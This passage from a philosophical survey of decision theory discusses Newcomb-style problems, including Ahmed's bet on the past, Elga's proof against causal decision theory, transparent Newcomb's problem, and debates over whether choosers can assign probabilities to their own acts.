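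A scientist could hardly stake her career on the parallel claim about the past, because an exact description of the early universe is far too complicated for anyone to grasp. She could only describe it indirectly, for instance as a state that, together with the laws, implies that there is no water on this lectern today. Dorr thinks it much less odd that the truth of such a claim should depend on where people put the water.

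P is an indirect claim of this kind. On Dorr's reading, it would have been false if you had taken the first bet and true if you had taken the second, so CDT recommends the second bet and you win your dollar. But his reading has trouble with other bets. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adapts Ahmed's cases into two problems with the same payoffs. The first is about whether any law of nature is ever broken, and the second is about whether the universe began in a particular exact state, c. In both, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken, and in the second you are also certain that the universe began in c.

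| | As you are certain it is | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet A in both problems. But on Lewis's reading, CDT recommends bet B in the problem about the laws. If you take A and win $10, you must think that if you had taken B, a law would have been broken and you would have won $11. If you take B and win $1, you must think that A would have paid nothing. Either way, B looks better by a dollar. On Dorr's reading, CDT recommends B in the problem about the initial conditions for the same reason.

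### Elga's two problems

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no way of supposing an act can give CDT all the answers its defenders want. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out his proof. In it, you are very confident, say 90 per cent, that a deterministic theory D is true, but you have no idea what D predicts you will do, because you don't know the exact state of the early universe. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, according to D, you will raise your hand.

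In the first problem, you bet that D is true by raising your hand, or that it is false by keeping your hand down. The prize is the same for either bet. Elga thinks you should raise your hand. In the second problem, you get a million dollars if H is true, and you also get a thousand dollars if you keep your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the prediction, so a two-boxer should keep her hand down.

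Write P₁ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ for your probabilities on the supposition that you keep it down. Elga leaves open how you arrive at them, but assumes that neither gives any probability to an impossible combination. If you prefer to keep your hand down in the second problem however small the extra prize is, H must be at least as probable under P₂ as under P₁. It follows that

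P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(D is false)

The first inequality holds because if you raise your hand and D is true, D must have predicted that you would, so H is true. The last holds because if you keep your hand down and H is true, D's prediction was false, so D is false. D is therefore at least as likely to be false on the supposition that you keep your hand down as it is to be true on the supposition that you raise it. The bet against D then looks at least as good as the bet on D, so CDT can't rank raising your hand above keeping it down in the first problem. For example, if you hold the probability of H fixed at 0.5, then D is at most 50 per cent likely on the supposition that you raise your hand, although you are 90 per cent sure of D.

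Lewis's reading keeps the past fixed, so it gives the wrong answer in the first problem and the two-boxer's answer in the second. Dorr's reading keeps the laws fixed, so it gives the right answer in the first problem. But on Dorr's reading, if D is true, H would have been true if you had raised your hand and false if you hadn't. So in the second problem CDT recommends raising your hand, which is equivalent to one-boxing. EDT recommends raising your hand in both problems.

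### Letting the probabilities change

Fusco accepts the proof but thinks it doesn't count against CDT. The laws of nature act as a predictor because you are sure that the true laws, whatever they are, predict your act correctly. You are also highly confident that the true laws are D. With any accurate predictor, what you think it predicted depends partly on what you think you will do. Learning about the prizes can therefore change your probabilities before you act, by changing what you expect to do.

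Fusco illustrates this with two problems set in New Jersey, where you can stay at home in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one, an excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75 per cent sure that you will stay, then on CDT staying is worth about $7.50 and going about $3.75. Once you are on the bus and sure that you are going, going is worth nearly $15 and staying almost nothing. In the other, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she expected. Going is better by $5 however confident you are that you'll stay.

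Someone who starts with the same beliefs in both problems can therefore end up certain of staying in one and certain of going in the other. On Skyrms's version of CDT, you shift your confidence towards whichever act currently looks better, so in the first problem you stay. Fusco prefers a version that permits any act that still looks best once you are sure you will perform it, so it also permits going to Secaucus and collecting $15.

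Fusco thinks Elga's problems work the same way. In the first, you become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In the second, you become confident that you will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but by the time you act, you have a different set in each problem.

However, the chain of inequalities applies to whatever probabilities you end up with. Suppose you are almost certain that you will raise your hand to bet on D. You put D at 0.9 and H at 0.95, so raising your hand has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If you hold H fixed, as CDT requires for a fact about the past, and imagine keeping your hand down to bet against D, then D must be false with a probability of at least 0.95, so betting against D still looks better. The New Jersey problems avoid this because the predictor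 there can be wrong about you without affecting any other prize, whereas if D is wrong about you, D is false and the bet against it pays.

Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise, and thinks you can deliberate without settling that question. But the value of betting against D depends on the answer. Treating the laws as a predictor like any other also causes a problem in Betting on the Past. If CDT recommends keeping your hand down in Elga's second problem because that act dominates, it should recommend Ahmed's first bet for the same reason, and you will lose a dollar.

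### Neither a miracle nor a different past

Gallow accepts both of the claims that seemed to conflict: if you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken, and if you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions would have been the same. He rejects combining them into a single claim and drawing conclusions from it.

He evaluates counterfactuals by intervening on the choice in structural causal models. On his test, your choice influences another fact only if that fact varies with your choice in a regular way across nearby possible worlds. One correct model contains your choice and whether a law is ever broken, and in that model your choice doesn't influence whether a law is broken. Another contains your choice and the initial conditions, and there your choice doesn't influence the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three variables, because every combination of their values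 would have to be possible. Once the initial conditions are fixed and no law is broken, only one choice is possible.

Gallow has an independent reason for this requirement. Suppose a die lands on 5, and you win because 5 is the only number that is both high (above 3) and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate inputs would imply that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd. But it might have landed on 2, which is even.

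With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends bet A in both of Gallow's problems, and the bet wins $10 each time. The counterfactuals also offer a way to avoid the conclusion of Elga's proof, which assumes that supposing an act gives you one set of probabilities for D and H together. But the theory doesn't always determine what CDT recommends. For example, Gallow considers a bet with the same payoffs on the combined proposition that no law is broken and the initial conditions were c, and the theory gives no answer because no correct model covers that proposition.

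He doesn't regard this as a counterexample to CDT, because he finds it unclear whether the combined proposition is outside your control. Two things can each be outside your control even when their combination isn't. For example, if you have a coin that you could toss but don't, you can't make it land heads, nor can you make it land tails, but you can make it land one way or the other by tossing it.

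Ahmed's own bet is harder for Gallow than the adapted problems. In those, his test gives the same result whether the nearby worlds contain small violations of the laws or slightly different pasts, but for P the results differ. If the nearby worlds share our past, P doesn't vary with your choice, so it is like any prediction made yesterday, and CDT recommends the first bet, which loses. If they obey our laws, P is true in every nearby world where you take the second bet and false in every one where you take the first. By Gallow's test your choice then influences P, so CDT recommends the second bet. Whether P counts as a prediction or as an effect of your choice therefore depends on whether the nearby worlds keep our past or our laws, a question Gallow hoped to avoid.

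### Facts that your decision does not affect

Kment changes the decision theory rather than the counterfactuals. He thinks CDT should hold fixed *all* the facts that your decision doesn't affect, including the past, the laws and whatever connections the laws imply. One such fact is that, given the laws, anyone who takes Ahmed's first bet has a past that makes P false. If you hold this fixed and suppose that you take the first bet, you must also suppose that you lose.

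If the past and the laws determine your act, only one act is compatible with all the unaffected facts, though you don't know which. Kment's solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If you are sure that they determine your act, this is the same as assuming that you perform it, so you get the values that EDT gives. If you are sure that they leave both acts open, you get the values that CDT gives. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average:

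K(a) = w × V(a) + (1 − w) × U(a)

V(a) is the EDT value of act a supposing that the unaffected facts determine what you do, and U(a) is its CDT value supposing that they don't. The weight w is your probability that the unaffected facts determine what you do, given that they are compatible with a.

Kment applies this to a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the chooser is sure that the past and the laws leave her choice open, two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000. If she is sure that they determine it, one-boxing is better by $979,000, as on EDT. The change is abrupt, since she should take both boxes even if the past gives one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, but only one box if that chance becomes a guarantee. Kment replies that the probability of the million, given that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts, jumps at the same point. That explains the jump's source,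 but it is still hard to see why the last ten-thousandth should matter so much.

A small suspicion of determinism is enough to make her take one box. Let δ be her probability that the past and the laws determine her choice, and suppose she thinks each act equally likely whether or not they do. Then w is δ/(2 − δ) for both acts, and one-boxing is better if

979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which means that δ must be above about 0.002. Few people can rule out determinism with that much confidence, so although Kment's theory keeps a place for two-boxing, it would rarely recommend it.

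On this theory, what matters is whether the unaffected facts leave your choice open, not whether P is a prediction or whether anybody has predicted anything. A chooser who is sure that those facts don't leave her choice open should take the second bet in Betting on the Past and raise her hand in both of Elga's problems. She should also take one box from a predictor that only looks up her birthplace and brain volume, provided its accuracy holds for her, and Susan should give up smoking in Neal's version of the lesion story. A two-boxer who adopts the theory to avoid losing a dollar to Ahmed has to accept these verdicts too.

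## A prediction the chooser can see

If both boxes are transparent, a chooser can tell what the predictor expected by looking for the million before she acts. By contrast, she can't read the past to find out what she will do, even if the past determines it.

She can now let her choice depend on the prediction, and there are four ways of doing so:

| How she responds | If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Predictions that would come true |
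|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $0 | One (full) |
| Always takes both | Both, $1,001,000 | Both, $1,000 | One (empty) |
| Does what was predicted | One box, $1,000,000 | Both, $1,000 | Two |
| Does the opposite | Both, $1,001,000 | One box, $0 | None |

In the ordinary problem, the chooser sees the same closed box whatever the prediction was, so she can't follow the plans in the last two rows. Slezak's imagined chooser, who wants to do the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, can't carry out her plan there, but she can do so easily if the boxes are transparent.

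### When accuracy stops measuring skill

Suppose the predictor knows exactly how a contrary chooser will respond. It could correctly predict, privately, that she will take both boxes if she sees the million and one box if she doesn't. But it can't show her a correct prediction, because it has to leave the box either full or empty, and she will falsify the prediction either way. With a compliant chooser, the predictor can toss a coin to decide whether to fill the box and still be right every time.

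A predictor may therefore have a good record without any skill. Suppose that 60 people in 100 do what they see predicted, ten do the opposite, and 30 make the same choice whatever they see. A predictor who knew them all perfectly could be right about at most 90. One who flipped a coin would be right about the 60 and roughly half of the 30, or about 75 in total. In the ordinary problem, flipping a coin gives the right prediction about half the time, whoever the choosers are.

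In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing a reasoner who is part of the world she reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude that nobody can set up the scenario for a chooser who does the opposite of whatever she sees predicted. Either the predictor isn't accurate or it doesn't reveal its prediction. They describe a similar problem for someone mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

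Demski and Garrabrant say that if a chooser acts as predicted in some situation, the predictor can control her by choosing which prediction to show her. A predictor that wants to keep its money can show the compliant chooser an empty box, and she takes both boxes, while a generous one can show her the million, and she takes only that box. Either prediction is correct because it causes her choice. The predictor only needs to select among the predictions that would come true, and doesn't need to deceive or hypnotize her.

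But the chooser also has some control, because her pattern of responses determines which predictions those are. If she always takes one box, whatever she sees, a predictor that is never wrong has to give her the million, even if it would rather not. For this to work, she must be prepared to leave with nothing if she sees an empty box, though she will never see one if the predictor is never wrong.

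### Predicting a response to a full box

The usual version of the transparent problem avoids the trouble with contrary choosers by changing what the predictor predicts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the rule that the million is in the box if and only if the predictor expected you to take one box if you saw it there. A contrary chooser would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She takes the empty box alone and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was only about what she would do if she saw the million.

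On this rule, a chooser who sees the million should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT. She knows what is in the box, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both brings $1,001,000. FDT recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to Gary Drescher, ask what would follow if the chooser's decision function gave each output for the input "full". Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99 and she takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. Then

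F(one box if full) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

F(both if full) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The calculation gives a large weight to her finding the box empty, even though she can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They compare the problem to one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and rescues her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they reach town. The two problems have the same structure, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these philosophers are responding to how the stories are told, or to the thought that the driver saved their life. But if they would pay out of gratitude, they have a reason to pay that doesn't apply to the boxes.

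Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knew she would be wearing it, she would face the ordinary problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. This is awkward for EDT, as was the test for the gene. But like Burgess's advice to commit early, it shows the value of adopting a policy before the prediction. Someone who can already see the million is certain to lose $1,000 if she leaves the small box.

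### Impossible situations and possible inputs

If the predictor never errs, it is hard to say what it predicts about a two-boxer. She never sees a full box, so a prediction of what she would do if she saw one seems to concern an impossible situation, and anything follows from a contradiction. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a forum post, raises this difficulty about Parfit's driver. If the driver is never wrong, someone who never pays will never reach town, so it is unclear what he predicts she would do there.

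If the driver made a mistake once in 10,000 trips, the non-payer would sometimes reach town, and the question would have an ordinary answer. But people may reasonably treat a driver who sometimes errs differently from one who never does. One could also say that the driver checks whether the non-payer's presence in town is consistent with the rest of the story. The post objects that all contradictory situations look alike, so it is unclear what anyone would commit to by resolving not to pay in one of them.

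The post's own solution is to predict the chooser's response to an input. A chess program can return a move for a position with nine white pawns, which no legal game could reach. Similarly, one can give a decision program the observations "I was in the desert, and now I am in town" and see whether it returns "pay". The driver then predicts a function from the chooser's observations to her actions. This function has a value even for observations she will never make, and in this sense a contrary chooser is perfectly predictable.

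The post's author later noticed that updateless decision theory already works this way. On this theory, as Demski and Garrabrant explain it, you should do whatever your earlier self would have committed you to doing. In their example, Alice can lose money because of what she would have done with a card she didn't draw. She draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But Bob understands how she reasons, so if she would show a low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents. Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory requires the earlier self to foresee every possible situation, which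 no real reasoner can do.

### Objections from the forum debate

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* argues that the usual wording of the problem leaves nothing to decide, because if you see the million and the predictor is perfect, you are going to take one box. It suggests reading "you see a full box" as "you, or a simulation of you, see a full box". One reader wrote a short program to show that, under this reading, a two-boxer can face a perfect predictor without contradiction, because the predictor shows a full box to her simulation and leaves the real box empty. The author agreed but insisted that the new reading needed justification.

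Readers also argued about whether the simulation would be you. One saw no sharp line between a person and a simulation of her, and the author replied that a forged signature is a forgery even if it matches the original atom for atom. Nobody has to settle this if the prediction concerns a function, because a predictor can prove what a program returns for the input "full" without simulating anyone.

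People are harder to treat as functions than programs are. A committed two-boxer who trusts the predictor completely and then sees a million dollars has to give up one of her beliefs. She might decide that the predictor has erred, that she is in a simulation, or that she is less committed to two-boxing than she thought, and her choice could depend on which she decides. The predictor would have to foresee how she handles evidence she considers impossible.

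*Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* discusses a related debate about a bet on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an oracle announces whether you will win your bet. If it announces a win, you win more by betting on the Red Sox, and if it announces a loss, you lose less by betting on them. EDT therefore seems to recommend always betting on the Red Sox, which loses 70 cents per bet on average, while always betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

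The post's answer is that the announcement has to be true only of the bet you actually make. If the Yankees are going to win and you would respond to "you will win" by backing them, the oracle can truthfully say it, even though it would have been false had you backed the Red Sox. But if you would respond to "you will win" by backing the Red Sox and to "you will lose" by backing the Yankees, the oracle must stay silent whenever the Yankees are going to win.

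One commenter objected that a forecaster who says something false is not an oracle, so there is no need to restrict its statements to particular worlds. Another, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a chooser who doesn't know in which worlds the announcement holds can hardly use it to compare her options. A forecast that a taxi will arrive in one minute is easy to use. You fetch your coat, because the taxi will come whether you fetch it or not. A forecast that you will have your coat on in time is much less helpful, because its truth depends on whether you fetch the coat.

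Nesov also imagined an oracle that charges you a large, mandatory fee after each announcement. You would then benefit from being disposed to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, because an oracle that never errs could not announce a prediction to you and so could not charge you.

The post claims that the baseball bet undermines two-boxing because it shows that a prediction can vary with the choice. But your choice helps determine whether your bet wins, not who wins the game. A causal decision theorist therefore holds fixed who wins the game, and she can hold fixed whether there is money in a box for the same reason.

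### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

Some philosophers find a vicious circle even when the boxes are closed. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. You are supposed to believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take, and they ask in which circumstances you will take them. If you had never heard of a predictor, you should obviously take both boxes, so they must be circumstances in which you believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take. But the prediction in that belief is also about a choice whose circumstances need to be specified. Specifying them brings in the same belief again, so a full description would never end.

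Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once. When an objector compares the predictor to a God who knows in advance what believers will do, Maitzen and Wilson reply that they don't claim to understand that idea either. They compare Newcomb's problem to the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems meaningful because all its words are meaningful.

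The regress arises only if a predictor has to describe the circumstances in full, and a predictor can refer to a situation without fully describing it. He can write on a card, "At noon tomorrow, in this room, she will take one box." The chooser's beliefs at noon, including those about the card, are part of the situation, but the card needn't list them. Similarly, a teacher can email her class, "Half of you won't read this message to the end." She is predicting how her students will respond to a message that contains her prediction, and they understand it.

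Pointing to "those circumstances" is a good answer when a time and a place fix which circumstances they are, though Maitzen and Wilson say it is no answer. One of Neal's conditions is that the chooser believes she knows the whole set-up as stated, and his list of conditions is still finite.

When the chooser can see the prediction, her choice may depend on the prediction, which in turn depends on her choice. This circle rules out a correct prediction only if it has no consistent solution. If she always does the opposite of what she is shown, no prediction shown to her can be correct, just as "This sentence is false" has no consistent truth value. In the ordinary problem, she doesn't see the prediction, and a correct one is possible whichever act she performs.

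Maitzen and Wilson also consider stating the problem in probabilities, with no mention of prediction. They reply that a rational chooser gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless she already accepts that it makes the million likely. The probability of the million given one-boxing is P(million and one box) / P(one box), which is undefined if P(one box) is zero, so she must first think that she might take one box. They see this as another regress. A chooser who is still deliberating can easily escape it, since she doesn't yet know what she will do and can learn the predictor's accuracy from other people's results. Maitzen and Wilson's reply does show that EDT requires the chooser to have a probability for her own act.

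### Probabilities for your own choice

Yudkowsky and Soares note, following Spohn, that a follower of EDT who is certain she will take both boxes can't evaluate taking only one, so she takes both no matter how accurate the predictor is.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program with a similar problem. It can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of what each act would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. One statement it might prove is "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, because in logic a conditional with a false first part is true. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The program can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the statement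 itself. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

A little uncertainty doesn't always help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chooser who can take $1 or $100 and who believes she almost always takes the $1. She thinks she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disturbed her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 check-up. On EDT, taking the $100 is therefore worth about −$900, so she takes the $1 and her belief about herself stays true.

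Levi and Spohn thought that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their own choices while they deliberate. (Spohn's later case for one-boxing is a separate matter.) In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Liu and Price (2019) ask in *Heart of DARCness* whether you can think it 70 per cent probable that you will do something while you are choosing whether to do it.

One argument that you can't assign probabilities to your own choices is about betting. If you don't mind whether you drink tea or coffee, you would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if you choose tea, because you could then choose tea. You would pay as much for a similar ticket on coffee. The two prices add up to nearly $2, but the probabilities of tea and coffee can't add up to more than 1, so the prices don't measure how likely you think each choice is. This is a problem if a probability is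 just a willingness to bet. But a friend who knows your habits can still think you are more likely to choose tea, and it is hard to see why you couldn't agree with her.

Joyce rejects Levi's thesis. He argues that CDT doesn't require people to predict their own acts, but that free agents must be able to form beliefs about what they will do.

Alan Hájek also rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), where he answers arguments for it, including ones based on agency and betting. If he is wrong, people lack probabilities for their options whenever they deliberate, which would be a problem for the usual definition of conditional probability and so for EDT. Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Her version is about whether you can rationally take account of evidence about what you are likely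 to do. Somebody could have a probability for her act and still be wrong to treat it as a reason. For example, a man who has broken every previous promise to stop drinking may know that he will probably drink tonight, but that doesn't give him a reason to drink.

Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they explain why Levi's thesis holds if, like Frank Ramsey, one defines degrees of belief by how people act, and show that a trivial extension of this model makes the thesis fail. They find that Joyce's disagreement with Levi's side depends on how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and that the two sides largely agree in substance. This seems right about the tea drinker, who may call her 70 per cent a prediction or a half-formed intention. But it doesn't help a follower of EDT, who needs a number for the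 formula whatever she calls it.

A chooser looking at a full box has strong evidence that she will take one box, but she can still take both. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a contrary chooser who is her own predictor. She prefers to do the opposite of whatever she predicts she will do, so she either predicts wrongly or acts against her preferences. The paper compares her case to the halting problem in computer science, where a program that does the opposite of what a tester predicts shows that no tester can be right about every program.

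Most people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they expect themselves to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a decision as a view of your own future that you reach from reasons for acting, without first needing evidence that you are likely to act that way. A chooser who decides to take one box because she wants the million also comes to expect that she will take it. Her expectation is usually correct because she carries out her decision.
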